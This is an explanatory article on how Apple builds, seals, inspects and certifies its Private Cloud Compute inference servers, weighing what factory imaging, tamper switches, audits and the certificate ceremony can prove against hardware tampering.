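# How Apple Builds, Seals and Checks Its Private Cloud Compute Servers, and What Those Steps Prove

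## What Apple's inference servers are and what Apple says about building them

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system for the more demanding features of Apple Intelligence, the AI functions in iPhones, iPads, Macs and some other Apple products. A small model on the device handles the requests it can. The device sends requests that need a larger model to a data center, where a server runs that model on the user's text and returns the result. Running a model in this way is called inference, as distinct from training it.

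Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 and promised that nobody except the user, not even Apple staff, would have access to the data in a request. To support that promise, it designed its own servers, which it calls PCC nodes, and published a short account of how it makes them. According to that account, Apple lists a node's components at the factory, takes high-resolution images of them, seals the machine and activates a tamper switch. Apple says it checks the node again at the data center before giving it the certificate that users' devices require.

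Some everyday Mac features send the user's text to these servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) sorted the features of macOS 15.4 by where they run. Proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran on the Mac, while summarizing a text, turning it into a table and suggesting replies in Mail used PCC. The system chooses where to run each feature without telling the user, and the researchers found no setting that keeps everything on the device.

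### Why the server has to read the request

A messaging service such as iMessage can use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, because the company running the service only has to pass messages on. A language model has to compute on the words of the prompt, so the machine that runs it needs them in readable form. Apple concedes in its June 2024 post introducing *Private Cloud Compute* that complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option".

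Encryption can still protect the request in transit, because the phone encrypts it for the node itself and the machines in between have no key. Once the node decrypts the request, though, privacy depends on what the node does with it. No cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete data it has decrypted, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, so the node's software has to delete it.

Users of most cloud services have to trust such software without checking it, and Apple gives reasons why that is risky. A new version might log more than the old one without outsiders noticing. An administrator fixing an outage might open a remote shell (a command line on the live server) and accidentally copy user data, or a criminal might steal the administrator's credentials to copy it. Apple's engineers therefore left remote shells and general-purpose logging out of the node's operating system, a cut-down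 and hardened relative of iOS. Only pre-specified logs and metrics may leave the node. The node also encrypts its data volume with random keys that it replaces at every reboot, so data left from before the reboot is unreadable.

None of this would help if Apple could secretly replace the software. So Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release for inspection, and it programs users' devices to send data only to nodes that can show they run a published release.

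### One request, from phone to server

When an iPhone uses PCC to summarize a long email, it bundles the text with the name of the model to use and a few parameters. It attaches a single-use token to show that the sender is allowed to use PCC. Apple's servers sign these tokens "blind", which should prevent anyone from matching a token to the person who received it. The phone then contacts the load balancer, a machine that spreads work across the fleet, and receives a list of some nodes that are probably free.

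Before encrypting anything, the phone checks the nodes on that list. Each node supplies an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it runs. The software is identified by measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints that change if the code changes.

Trust in a node's signatures depends on the keys that make them, and those keys depend on the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips. Each Secure Enclave contains a UID, which Apple describes in its platform security documentation as a unique root cryptographic key. Because the node's keys depend on that UID, they are tied to one physical chip. The Secure Enclave also protects the keys that decrypt users' requests, and Apple guarantees that nobody can copy or extract them.

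The phone now looks for a valid certificate, which is Apple's signed confirmation that these keys belong to a server that passed its checks. It also compares the measurements with the transparency log, a public list of software releases. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. If there is no valid certificate or the measurements don't match the log, the phone sends nothing to that node.

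If both succeed, the phone encrypts the request and wraps the decryption key so that only the approved nodes can unwrap it. The phone sends the package through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. A node unwraps the key, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the email.

### What an altered server could do

Every protection in that sequence assumes that the hardware still works the way Apple built it. An attacker who opened a node and extracted its signing key could sign a statement listing the approved software while running any program, and the phone couldn't detect the difference.

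A subtler attacker might leave the keys and the software alone and add a hardware component that copies data while the node processes it. The attestation would still be true, because the node would be running the published release and its measurements would match the log, but the email would leak. Conventional remote attestation certifies only which binary code is running on a distant machine. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper on what PCC can prove, treats this limit as basic to the method. Such attestation would not detect the added component, and a researcher would not find it by studying the published software.

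Apple includes people like this in its threat model, the description of the attackers its designers set out to withstand. The model covers someone with physical access to a node and enough skill to "subvert some of the hardware security properties of the system", possibly to the point of extracting data during processing. Apple therefore does not claim that its chip will withstand everyone who has physical access to a server.

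Apple's first answer is a hardened supply chain, which should make a hardware attack at scale "prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered". Its second is to limit what a small attack can achieve. Apple routes requests using a method it calls target diffusion, which should stop anyone from steering a chosen person's data to a compromised node. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits described this goal as new to machine learning and said it also mitigates hardware leaks.

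Apple writes that the factory and data-center steps "broadly protect hardware from compromise", and it also uses target diffusion to defend against "smaller, more sophisticated attacks that might otherwise avoid detection". So by Apple's own account, an altered server could go undetected. It is fair to judge the hardware steps by whether they would catch a campaign to alter many servers, since Apple has not promised that they would catch every altered server.

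### The hardware paragraph, clause by clause

Apple describes how it makes and admits a server in one paragraph of the June 2024 post. The paragraph begins with the factory, where, Apple writes, "we inventory and perform high-resolution imaging" of each node's components. This wording could describe work by Apple's employees or by a contract manufacturer's staff. Apple does not specify which components it covers, what kind of imaging it uses, or what anyone later compares the images with.

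The imaging happens "before each server is sealed and its tamper switch is activated". The word "each" suggests that Apple images every server, not just a sample. Apple gives no details about the seal or the switch. The missing details about the switch matter more, because a switch that erases the node's keys would protect users far better than one that only records an opening for later review, and Apple's wording is compatible with both.

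When the server reaches the data center, Apple performs "extensive revalidation" before allowing it into PCC. The "re-" suggests a comparison with the factory records, which would be the obvious use for them, but Apple does not say so. Apple adds that multiple Apple teams "cross-check data from independent sources". This presumably makes it harder for one dishonest employee to get a bad server approved, but all the teams work for Apple, and Apple does not identify the sources.

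Apple mentions only one outside party, writing that the process is "further monitored by a third-party observer not affiliated with Apple". Because this comes in the passage on data-center revalidation, "the process" most likely means those checks. A generous reading would include everything from manufacturing onward, but the text does not settle the question, so it is not firm evidence that an independent party watches the imaging or the sealing. Apple does not name the observer, and "monitored" is a looser word than "tested" or "certified".

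At the end, Apple issues each node a certificate for "keys rooted in the Secure Enclave UID", and a user's device will not send data to a node whose certificate it cannot validate. This is the only step whose result the device can check. The device receives neither the images nor the switch reading, so it relies on Apple's signature as assurance that the earlier steps went well. The certificate covers keys that belong to a chip, so only the earlier steps can establish whether the board and case around that chip are still the ones that left the factory.

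The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined part of this sequence. Apple's SOC 3 report for 2026 contains the firm's opinion and Apple's own description of how it prepares nodes for service. The table compares that description with the 2024 paragraph.

| Step | Where it happens | Apple, June 2024 post | Apple, June 2026 audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Factory | Named, without detail | No inventory named; a general requirement to maintain chain of custody |
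| Imaging of components | Factory | "High-resolution"; method not given | Absent from the running text |
| Sealing | Factory | Named, without detail | Absent from the running text |
| Activation of the tamper switch | Factory, by the natural reading | Named; effect not given | Absent from the running text |
| Revalidation | Data center | "Extensive"; several Apple teams and an outside observer | Controls to confirm that the node arrived in the state in which it left the factory; no observer in the running text |
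| Certificate | End of the process; place not given | For keys rooted in the UID | Offline signing after five checks, with members of three Apple teams present |

Apple's sentence uses only "and" to join inventory with imaging, and sealing with the switch, so the order within each pair is a guess. The two descriptions overlap mainly in the last two rows of the table. The 2024 post is more specific about the middle rows, but no auditor has confirmed that account.

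### The public record

Most of what is public about these steps comes from Apple. The company wrote its June 2024 post about them before the service opened to users, and called it an initial technical overview with more detail to follow.

That treatment came on October 24, 2024, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Apple released a Security Guide to PCC, along with source code for some components and the Virtual Research Environment, a tool that runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. In the accompanying post, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple invited anyone interested to verify its claims. Outsiders can verify much of what Apple says about the software, but they can't use these tools to check the factory steps, because a virtual node isn't manufactured.

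The guide has a page called "Hardware Integrity". The monitoring service ConductAtlas captured its entry in the table of contents, which reads "Hardware used for PCC is subject to rigorous security processes." Like the 2024 post, the page is a statement by Apple about itself. Apple also revises the guide, so the date of the version matters to anyone who relies on its wording. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows 45 sentences added to the front page on July 7, 2026, which the service classed as an expansion of the documentation and not a substantive change to how PCC works. The service detected another edit on August 14.

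The audit reports are a different sort of evidence because an outside firm tested Apple's controls before giving its opinion. Apple's SOC 3 report for 2025, which Ernst & Young dated February 4, 2026, covers the year to July 31, 2025. The report in the table is dated June 25, 2026, and covers the twelve months to April 30, 2026. Apple lists two more, for periods ending in October 2025 and January 2026, because it issues a new report each quarter covering a rolling twelve-month period. A SOC 3 report is the short public version of such an audit. It gives the accountant's opinion but omits the list of tests, so readers learn that the controls passed but not how rigorously the firm tested them.

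Independent research has mostly studied PCC from the user's side. In a study presented at a security conference in the summer of 2026, Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones and tested how Apple's servers responded to altered tokens. Their results concern how the service treats requests, not how Apple builds the machines.

Apple's post on Google's data centers, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, is an announcement dated June 8, 2026. It covers servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. For these servers, Apple describes an append-only ledger of the hardware but does not mention imaging, seals or tamper switches. Apple wrote that the servers' protections would gradually reach their full extent during a summer preview, and it promised more technical detail in a later update to the Security Guide.

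## Inventory and imaging of components at the factory

Apple did not specify in its June 2024 post whether the factory images are photographs or X-rays, or what they are for. Readers can check for those details on the "Hardware Integrity" page of Apple's current Security Guide. In the Ernst & Young audit report, EY (2026), Apple adds only that preparing its nodes relies on "the same manufacturing integrity, rigor, and oversight" as its customer devices. That phrase doesn't commit Apple to any particular check.

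The imaging method determines which alterations Apple could notice. Electronics makers have long used both photographs and X-rays, so we can work out roughly what each would show.

### Why make a list as well as a picture

An inventory is a list of the parts in a machine, usually with each part's maker, model and serial number. A guide from NIST, the US standards agency, shows how organizations can check a delivered computer against such a list. The manufacturer signs the list at the factory, and the buyer's software later detects which parts the machine contains and compares them with the list. NIST took on the project because most organizations look only at a computer's visible state and accept the origin of its parts without checking.

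Serial numbers can reveal that someone has replaced a storage drive with an identical-looking one of the same model. But the list covers only parts that report a serial number, and a spy who solders a listening device to a board won't give it one. A picture could still show the device, so it makes sense for Apple to both record serial numbers and take pictures.

### From picture to decision

The reference for the comparison can be the design files, which give each part and its position, or a "golden" board that engineers have examined and accepted. A camera photographs each new board under fixed lighting. Software uses marks printed on the board to align the photo with the reference, then looks for parts that are missing, turned around, out of place or wrongly labelled.

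No two unaltered boards look exactly alike, because solder reflects light differently, suppliers change the printing on their chips, and a factory may buy the same capacitor from two companies. Someone therefore has to decide how much difference the software should tolerate. If the tolerance is too tight, the software flags many unaltered boards, and if it is too loose, altered boards pass. A person then examines each flagged board and decides whether the difference is harmless.

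Factories already use machines like this to find manufacturing faults. The machines usually check that the expected parts are present and the right way round. These checks may miss an extra part where the design has none, so a factory that wants to find implants has to search the empty areas too. Mehta (2020), in a journal article on such attacks, argued that circuit boards need new methods of visual inspection and described the research problems that remained in automating it.

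Ordinary photographs should reveal a chip added to the surface, a missing part, or a replacement with a different shape or label. They can't show what lies under a metal shield or a heatsink, or between the layers of the board. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes leaked pictures of an alleged PCC server in which an Apple logo is visible on one chip because someone has wiped off the thermal paste. Apple has not confirmed that the pictures are genuine. If they are, a photograph of the finished assembly would miss some of the most important chips, and Apple would need to image the boards before fitting the heatsinks.

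X-rays overcome most of these obstacles. They can show the solder joints under a chip, the wiring in the inner layers and a part buried in the board. They might also show that a package with the right label contains a chip of the wrong size. But detailed X-ray scans take much longer than photographs and generally can't capture printed labels.

Neither method would reveal a small change to a chip's circuits, because transistors are too small to see at the resolution used for whole boards. Pictures also don't show firmware (the software stored in a component), since a memory chip looks the same whatever it holds. To check the node's own software, PCC relies on the measurements that the phone checks before it sends anything.

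PCC's design makes its security somewhat less dependent on imaging. In the audit report, Apple counts only its own chip and the related software as the trusted computing base, the part of the system that must work correctly for the privacy promises to hold. A corrupted fan controller, for example, shouldn't have the keys to read a request. Apple's M-series chips also carry their working memory in the same package as the processor, so the board has no exposed memory wiring for an implant to tap. An attacker who wants the text of a request would therefore do best to get inside that package, where imaging is least useful.

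In *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues (2022) proposed testing boards electrically instead, by measuring their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Adding, removing or replacing a part can change the impedance even if the part is out of sight. But ageing also changes a board's physical characteristics, and the measurement still has to be compared with one from a board known to be sound.

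All of these methods fail if the reference is wrong. If an attacker adds an extra part to the design files or the golden board, every board with that part will match the reference.

### Would imaging catch an attack at scale?

Apple claims that its hardened supply chain makes a hardware attack at scale likely to be discovered. Imaging could achieve this even if it often missed individual altered boards. For example, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Apple, if an attacker alters ten of 10,000 boards and the inspection catches each altered board half the time, the chance that it misses all ten is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. It therefore has about a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker alters only one board, the inspection misses it half the time.

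If *n* boards are altered and the inspection catches each with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for inspections of different quality.

| Chance of catching each altered board | 1 altered board | 10 altered boards | 100 altered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
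| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of sound boards, inspectors will have to check about 50 of them by hand, along with about five of the ten altered ones. A factory could easily handle that many, but an inspector who finds an innocent explanation for ten boards out of eleven may come to expect one and miss an altered board. Even if the inspector recognizes only 80% of the altered boards that the software flags, the chance of catching each altered board falls only from 50% to 40%, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten is still 99.4%.

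So far this supports Apple. Even a mediocre inspection becomes a good one when the attacker has to beat it many times.

The calculation is weak because it assumes that the chance of discovery is independent for each board. Boards altered by one attacker will probably all carry the same implant, and a camera that misses it once may miss it every time. If the 50% expresses doubt about whether the camera can see this kind of implant at all, the chance of discovery is 50% whether one board is altered or ten. Lighting and placement vary a little from board to board, so the real chance for ten boards is probably somewhere between 50% and the figure that independence would give. But Apple has announced that it images its servers, so a competent attacker would choose an alteration that doesn't show up in images.

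A corrupted reference is worse, because an attacker could then alter all 10,000 boards without the comparison flagging any of them. Having different people keep the design files and run the production line would help.

Scale does help Apple in another way, provided it keeps the images. After finding one altered board, its staff could search the images of every other board for the same alteration, including boards in servers already running. The attacker would risk detection in every later search as well as in the first inspection. In its June 2024 post, Apple doesn't say whether it keeps the images or for how long.

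Apple's claim looks reasonable for parts that someone adds, removes or visibly swaps on many boards. Imaging adds little evidence about changes inside a chip, so for those the claim depends on how expensive and difficult they are to make.

### The 2016 and 2018 reports

In March 2016, years before PCC, the technology news site The Information reported that Apple suspected unknown parties of intercepting its servers during shipping and adding chips and firmware. According to the site's unnamed source, Apple had at one point assigned people to photograph motherboards and annotate each chip with its function and why it was there. This is the same comparison done by hand, using the engineers' knowledge of the design as the reference. The site presented the suspicion as one of Apple's motives for designing its own servers, but it did not show that anyone had tampered with Apple's servers.

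In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published a much more serious allegation in "The Big Hack". It reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on motherboards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American server company. The boards had reportedly gone to almost 30 companies, including Apple, which was said to have found such chips in 2015. Bloomberg attributed the account to unnamed officials and company insiders.

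Apple replied that it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server. Supermicro also denied the story, and in December 2018 it told customers that an outside investigations firm had found no malicious hardware on its boards. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version of the allegations in 2021, but has never produced one of the chips for others to examine.

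The story prompted engineers to ask how such an attack would work. Mehta examined it from the attacker's side and then the investigator's, and described weaknesses in how companies buy and assemble circuit boards. This is evidence that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't settle whether one happened.

The details of Bloomberg's story are useful for judging Apple's imaging, even to a reader who doesn't believe the story. Bloomberg described chips about the size of a grain of rice, disguised as a common component. A person glancing at the board might well overlook one, but a careful comparison with the design would reveal the extra component. One of Bloomberg's sources described an even thinner chip, hidden between the layers of the board. A photograph would not show that chip, but an X-ray would have a fair chance of doing so.

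### The move to Houston

In February 2025, Apple announced that it and its manufacturing partners would begin building PCC servers in Houston, Texas, later that year. Manufacturers outside the United States had built the earlier servers. In October 2025, Apple announced that the Houston factory was shipping servers. The factory is part of a US investment program that iClarified puts at $600 billion.

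The move means that servers bound for American data centers no longer make an international journey. Fewer carriers and warehouses handle the finished machines, and they don't have to pass through customs, so there is less opportunity for the kind of interception described in the 2016 report. The move helps less with data centers abroad. In the audit report, Apple lists shared facilities "around the world" among the places where PCC runs, and servers built in Texas would still have to travel to those outside the United States.

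The Houston factory doesn't make everything that goes into a server. The chip manufacturer TSMC makes Apple's M-series processors in Taiwan, and pictures of a board reveal less about the processor than about any other component. Assembling servers in Texas doesn't shorten the processor's journey to the factory. Moving assembly there does change which governments can most easily access the assembly line, and whether that is an improvement depends on which governments the user is worried about.

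The announcement referred to manufacturing partners, so Apple's own staff may not run the line. EY's opinion on Apple's controls lists control failures at a vendor or business partner among the limits that no such audit can remove. If a partner's employee could both alter a board and replace its image, the comparison would not detect the change. Apple could guard against this by having different people take the images and store them, or by sending the images straight to its own systems.

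Apple may also have to track custody of individual modules within a server. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* describes leaked photographs of a chassis whose modules have latches so that a technician can swap them in service. One photograph shows eight M5 boards on a single carrier. If production servers are built this way, replacing a module would install boards that don't appear in the server's factory images. Apple requires a chain of custody for a node's hardware "over its entire lifecycle", so a spare module would need its own inventory, images and documented route from the factory to the data center.

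## The sealed chassis and the tamper switch

The factory images show a server as it was at the time of imaging. When the server reaches a data center, perhaps weeks later, Apple needs a reason to believe that it still matches them. Apple says in its June 2024 post that the factory seals each server and activates its tamper switch after imaging, and these two precautions could provide that reason.

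Apple doesn't explain there what the seal consists of. Dell introduced a service in 2020 to put tamper-evident seals on a device and its box before shipping, and on the whole pallet if the customer wants. For its servers, Dell announced an embedded certificate that lets a customer check on arrival that the machine matches what was ordered and built. A seal needs no power, but it helps only if somebody inspects it on arrival and can tell an intact seal from a replacement. Apple's wording could describe a seal like Dell's or just a case that has been screwed shut.

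### How a tamper switch works

The usual sensor is a small spring-loaded button that the lid holds down. Lifting the lid releases the button, which opens or closes an electrical circuit. Other designs put a magnet in the lid and a magnetic sensor below it, or a light sensor inside the dark case. These sensors detect that the case is open, but not what a person does inside it.

The circuit latches when the lid opens and stays in an "opened" state until someone resets it, so closing the lid doesn't hide the event. Some designs also store the time of the opening or count the openings. A counter that can only go up is especially useful because a reset can't hide an opening. If the count is 3 when the factory seals the server and 4 when the data center checks it, someone has opened the lid in between.

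Workers open and close a server many times while they build it, so a record of openings from that period would be useless. "Activating" the switch presumably means starting the record once the lid has been closed for the last time.

The circuit also has to work while the server is in a truck without mains power. A small battery can keep it running, or a mechanical latch can record an opening without electricity. If the battery runs out in a warehouse, a cautious design treats that as an opening, because someone could have opened the chassis while the circuit had no power.

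Finally, a chip has to read the switch and log any opening. In many servers, a small management processor, separate from the main chips, does this. The choice of chip matters for PCC because a separate management processor would be outside the node's trusted computing base, and a person who had the case open could have replaced that processor too.

A signed reading would be stronger evidence. The data center could send the node a random number, and the Secure Enclave could sign that number together with the state of the switch. The signature would show which chip signed the reading, and the random number would show that the reading was new. The reading's accuracy would still depend on the sensor.

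Apple doesn't say in the 2024 post whether the switch works without mains power, who reads it or whether the node signs the result. Any newer details would be on the Security Guide's "Hardware Integrity" page. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured also includes a page called "Anticipating Attacks", on how PCC withstands the threats Apple expects.

### Recording an opening or erasing the keys

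A tamper switch that only records an opening gives no protection until someone checks the record. By contrast, a payment terminal typically erases its keys automatically when someone opens it, and so do many hardware security modules, the hardened devices that store signing keys. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, requires a Level 2 device to show evidence of tampering. A Level 3 device must also erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover.

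The table compares the two kinds of switch, assuming that the erasing switch destroys the keys a PCC node needs to identify itself and decrypt requests.

| Event | Switch that records | Switch that erases keys |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the server during shipping | Apple finds out if its staff read the record | The server can't use its old identity, whether or not anyone reads a record |
| Someone opens it while it is serving users | It keeps serving until staff or software react | It can no longer decrypt requests |
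| The switch trips by mistake | Staff investigate and reset the record | The server needs new keys and a new certificate |
| An insider misuses the power to reset | The opening may leave no trace | The keys are still gone, so the insider must also get the server certified again |

Apple doesn't specify in its 2024 post which kind of switch it uses. In the audit report by EY, Apple promises a process that validates hardware "physically, logically and cryptographically", and it requires each node to be "untampered Apple silicon". Apple (2025) used the same phrases in the earlier report. These phrases fit either kind of switch, and "silicon" more naturally means the chip than the case around it. The running text of the two reports doesn't name the switch, though one of the five checks before certification may read it.

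The node replaces its data-volume keys when it reboots, not when someone opens the lid, so this is not an erasing tamper switch. Replacing the keys protects data the node wrote earlier, but it does not protect later requests from someone who adds a component and closes the case.

The node's identity is also harder to erase than a stored file, because the certified keys depend on a UID that Apple fuses into the chip during manufacture. To erase that identity, a tamper switch would probably have to destroy some other secret that the keys also depend on. Apple could build such a system, but nothing in the 2024 post implies that it has.

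The order of the steps is weak evidence that the switch records an opening rather than disabling the node. Apple activates the switch at the factory, before the node has a certificate or has handled any requests, so there is little worth erasing during shipping. A recording switch is enough for that journey if staff read it before they certify the node. Interception during shipping is also the threat that Apple reportedly suspected in 2016, although a spokesperson declined to comment on that report, according to Fortune (2016). Users therefore shouldn't assume that opening a PCC node disables it.

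### Why the images and the switch depend on each other

The server maker HPE warns its customers that tampering can happen on the factory floor or in transit. Apple's images show what was in the case before it left the factory, and the tamper switch shows whether anyone opened the case afterward. Apple needs both because an untouched switch would not rule out an implant that was there from the start.

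This affects how much protection the two steps give together. Suppose, with invented figures, that imaging detects 90% of alterations made before sealing and the switch detects 60% of later openings. An attacker can choose the easier route and open the server during shipping, after the factory has imaged it. That attacker has to get past only the switch, so 40% of those attacks succeed. The success rate would be 4%, the product of the two failure rates, if every attacker had to get past both steps.

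Apple could improve this by imaging the components again at the data center. Someone who tampered with a server in transit would then have to get past both the switch and the second set of images, and the 4% figure would apply if the two checks failed independently. Staff would have to read the switch before taking the images, because opening the case would trip it.

Neither the imaging nor the switch covers the server between the time it is imaged and the time the switch is activated. To see some of the chips, Apple would need to photograph the boards before fitting the heatsinks, and workers would still have to handle the boards afterwards. Apple doesn't specify how long that takes or who watches.

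### What to ask about the switch's record

A clean reading from a recording switch means very little if anyone with physical access can clear the record, but it is good evidence if clearing the record takes people from two teams and leaves an entry that neither team can delete. Apple requires members of three teams to be present when it issues certificates. A similar rule for resets would make sense, but Apple doesn't mention one in its 2024 post.

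Legitimate repairs make this harder, because every repair that involves lifting the lid should trip the switch. Before resetting it, staff have to show that the technician changed only what the work order listed, ideally by imaging the new parts and the area around them. Repairs also test the switch. If a technician opens a server and no record appears, the switch is broken, and its earlier clean readings are not evidence that the server stayed closed.

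It is also unclear whether anyone monitors the switch once the server is handling requests. Apple lets only pre-specified logs and metrics leave a node, so these would have to include the switch's state unless a separate processor reports it. Apple expects the companies that run its shared data centers to film the access points to server locations and keep the images for 90 days, so if staff check the switch only at a yearly inspection, the video that could show who was there may already be gone. EY did not examine those companies' controls.

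Google describes a faster approach for its own data centers. It collects signals from the hardware and the building, then picks out a small set of high-risk events that need immediate action, such as a machine reporting an open chassis together with an alarm from the rack's door. Software responds automatically, so the response doesn't depend on a guard reaching the rack in time.

Combining the lid and rack-door signals also reduces false trips, which vibration, a badly fitted lid or a weak battery might cause. Suppose that a fleet's lid switches produce ten false signals a month and that at any moment one rack door in 1,000 is giving a false alarm. If the faults are independent, the two will coincide on the same machine about 0.01 times a month, or roughly once in eight years. An operator can tolerate a drastic response to false alarms that rare. But an employee with permission to open the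 rack sets off no door alarm, so the operator still needs some response to a lid signal alone.

Even a well-run tamper switch monitors only the lid. A server also has openings for air and cables, and some attacks don't require opening the case. The switch trips the same way whether a technician is replacing a fan or a spy is adding a chip. A tripped switch justifies taking the server out of service and inspecting it, but an untripped one is weaker evidence that the hardware is unchanged.

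### The August 2026 photographs

On August 24, 2026, X user @hsuchingpo posted photographs with a Chinese caption meaning "Apple M5 server". The user described the machine as "most likely" part of PCC. The photographs show the inside of a flat, rack-mounted case. iClarified describes up to 32 removable boards that slide into a shared connector panel, with heatsinks along the columns and fans at both ends. Two flash storage chips are also visible on the board with the exposed Apple chip.

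A service diagram inside the lid shows board positions and Apple part numbers. Notebookcheck counted 14 numbered positions on it, which is hard to reconcile with 32 boards, and suggested the diagram may not match the layout one-to-one. Neither outlet describes a seal or a tamper switch. That is weak evidence that the machine lacks one, since a switch is small and the photographs show only part of the case.

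All information about the photographs' origin comes from one account. Cult of Mac called them unverified but said the user has a good record of Apple hardware leaks. *In Private-Cloud* (van Genabith, 2026) noted that Apple had not confirmed that the machine is a production PCC server. tbreak reported that AppleInsider and Notebookcheck had both matched the photographs to promotional pictures from Apple's Houston factory. In February, Apple (2026) had announced an expansion of AI server production there. However, Notebookcheck's article does not compare the photographs with Apple's pictures, and it warns that the machine may be an engineering or preproduction build.

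Reports that don't depend on the photographs provide better support. 9to5Mac reported that Apple was using M5 chips in PCC, which had previously run on the M2 Ultra. According to Apfelpatient, a version of the PCC software refers to a new server model, J226C, which reportedly uses the M5. These reports make an M5 server plausible, but they don't connect this machine to a data center. The photographs probably show real Apple hardware, though its history is unknown.

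The pictures don't show that someone opened a server in service, because they don't establish that the machine was a production server with a certificate or that it was opened after the factory activated its switch. It could be a prototype that never had an active switch, or a server that Apple had retired. The user also claimed that nobody outside Apple can activate the hardware, because it needs a separate control computer and a control account. If that is true, the machine was probably not running when an outsider photographed it. If it was once a PCC node, the more pressing question is how it left Apple's custody.

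If production servers use this layout, up to 32 boards would sit under one lid, and each might be a node with its own certificate. A technician who opened the case to replace one board would have access to up to 31 others, so Apple would have to decide whether to recheck them all before resetting the switch.

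## Checks on arrival and the issuing of a server's certificate

A server that has just reached a data center can't serve users yet, because their devices won't send data to a node without a certificate. Before issuing one, Apple has to determine whether this is the machine that left the factory and whether anyone changed it on the way. In its system description for EY's 2026 report, Apple says it wants to confirm that the node arrived in the "exact same state it left the manufacturing facility".

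"Exact same state" makes most sense as a standard for the hardware and its configuration. It can't apply literally to the software, because Apple may publish a new release while a server sits in a warehouse, and the server would then need an update before going into service. Apple checks the server's software against the approved releases in the transparency log, regardless of what the factory installed.

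### Between the truck and the ceremony

Apple publishes very little about what its staff do when they unpack a server. The obvious steps would be to use the factory's records to compare serial numbers with the inventory, read the tamper switch before anyone lifts the lid, and image the boards again. Staff could also ask the Secure Enclave to sign a random number. If the factory had recorded the chip's public key, a valid signature would show that the chip is the original, which a photograph can't show. These steps are guesses about good practice, since Apple mentions none of them in its 2024 post or in the running text of the audit report.

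Apple keeps some servers in shared data centers run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on those companies for physical security. A server may therefore wait in a loading bay that another company guards. Apple doesn't specify whether it inspects these servers there or at one of its own sites first.

Whatever the inspection involves, its results have to reach the people who issue certificates, probably as data. The program that runs the final checks can print the web addresses it queries for each check, so at least some of the checks consist of requesting a record from another computer system. The people issuing the certificates don't have to be near the servers, and they couldn't look inside each one when a batch contains thousands.

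### The certificate ceremony

A certificate authority uses a signing key to certify that a public key belongs to a particular machine. Anyone who stole the signing key could certify any computer. Apple keeps the authority for PCC offline, with its key in hardware security modules (HSMs), so that an intruder on the company's network can't simply send it a request. Some of Apple's data centers contain certificate authority facilities.

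Engineers call a scripted session for using such a key a ceremony. Apple's goes roughly like this:

1. Members of three separate Apple teams take part, forming a quorum, the minimum group that has to be present.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, the program that automates most of the session.
3. The toolkit runs its checks on every node in the batch.
4. Apple generates a signing request for each node that passes all five checks.
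5. The offline authority signs the requests, and each signature produces a certificate for one node.

Apple doesn't identify the three teams in this description. Elsewhere in the report, it lists the groups that support PCC: Crypto Services manages keys and certificates, Apple Services Engineering develops the service, and Site Reliability Engineering keeps it running. Apple doesn't say whether these groups are the same three teams.

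The protection the quorum gives also depends on how Apple enforces it, and Apple's description fits both a technical control and a written rule. Many HSMs can divide the power to sign among several smart cards, so that the device won't sign until enough cardholders have inserted theirs. If Apple uses such a scheme, two teams can't sign anything without the third. If the quorum is only a rule in the instructions, two people with access to the HSM could break that rule.

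The toolkit's version check comes first because a modified toolkit could falsely report that every node had passed. A person or a separate program has to compare the toolkit with a trusted fingerprint, since whoever modified the toolkit could also modify a check that the toolkit ran on itself. An approved toolkit can still contain a mistake, which it would repeat across thousands of servers.

### The five checks

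A node has to pass all five checks to get a certificate, but the running text of the audit report establishes only how many there are. Apple's report for the year to July 2025 also required five, in almost the same words, so the ceremony probably didn't change much between the two audits.

Apple does describe what the whole process has to achieve. The node must be genuine Apple silicon that nobody has tampered with, its specification and configuration must meet Apple's published policies, and Apple must have kept track of who held the hardware. Each requirement could correspond to one check or several, so matching them to the five checks would be guesswork.

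The software check is clearer. The toolkit requests each node's runtime measurements and compares them with the approved values from the transparency log. A user's phone also makes this comparison later, but it is useful during the ceremony because some of the other checks may rely on what the node reports about itself. A node running unknown software could report a false serial number or switch reading.

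This check can't guarantee what software the node will run later, but it doesn't need to, because phones will check the new measurements each time Apple updates the software, which will happen many times during the server's life. Nobody repeats the hardware inspection for each request, so phones have to rely on the certificate as evidence of its result for as long as the certificate is valid.

False alarms are a practical problem at this scale. Suppose each of the five checks wrongly rejects one sound node in 1,000. In a batch of 3,000 nodes, about 15 sound ones would then fail. Apple doesn't say what happens to a node that fails, and how staff respond affects how good the checks are. If they usually correct a database entry and run the check again, they might do the same for a server that someone has altered.

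### Repeating a check by hand

Apple built functions into the toolkit for examining its work. An operator can run all the checks, or just one, on a chosen node. The toolkit can also print the web addresses it queries for a check, so that the operator can make the same queries without the toolkit. For one check on one node, it can show the full request and response.

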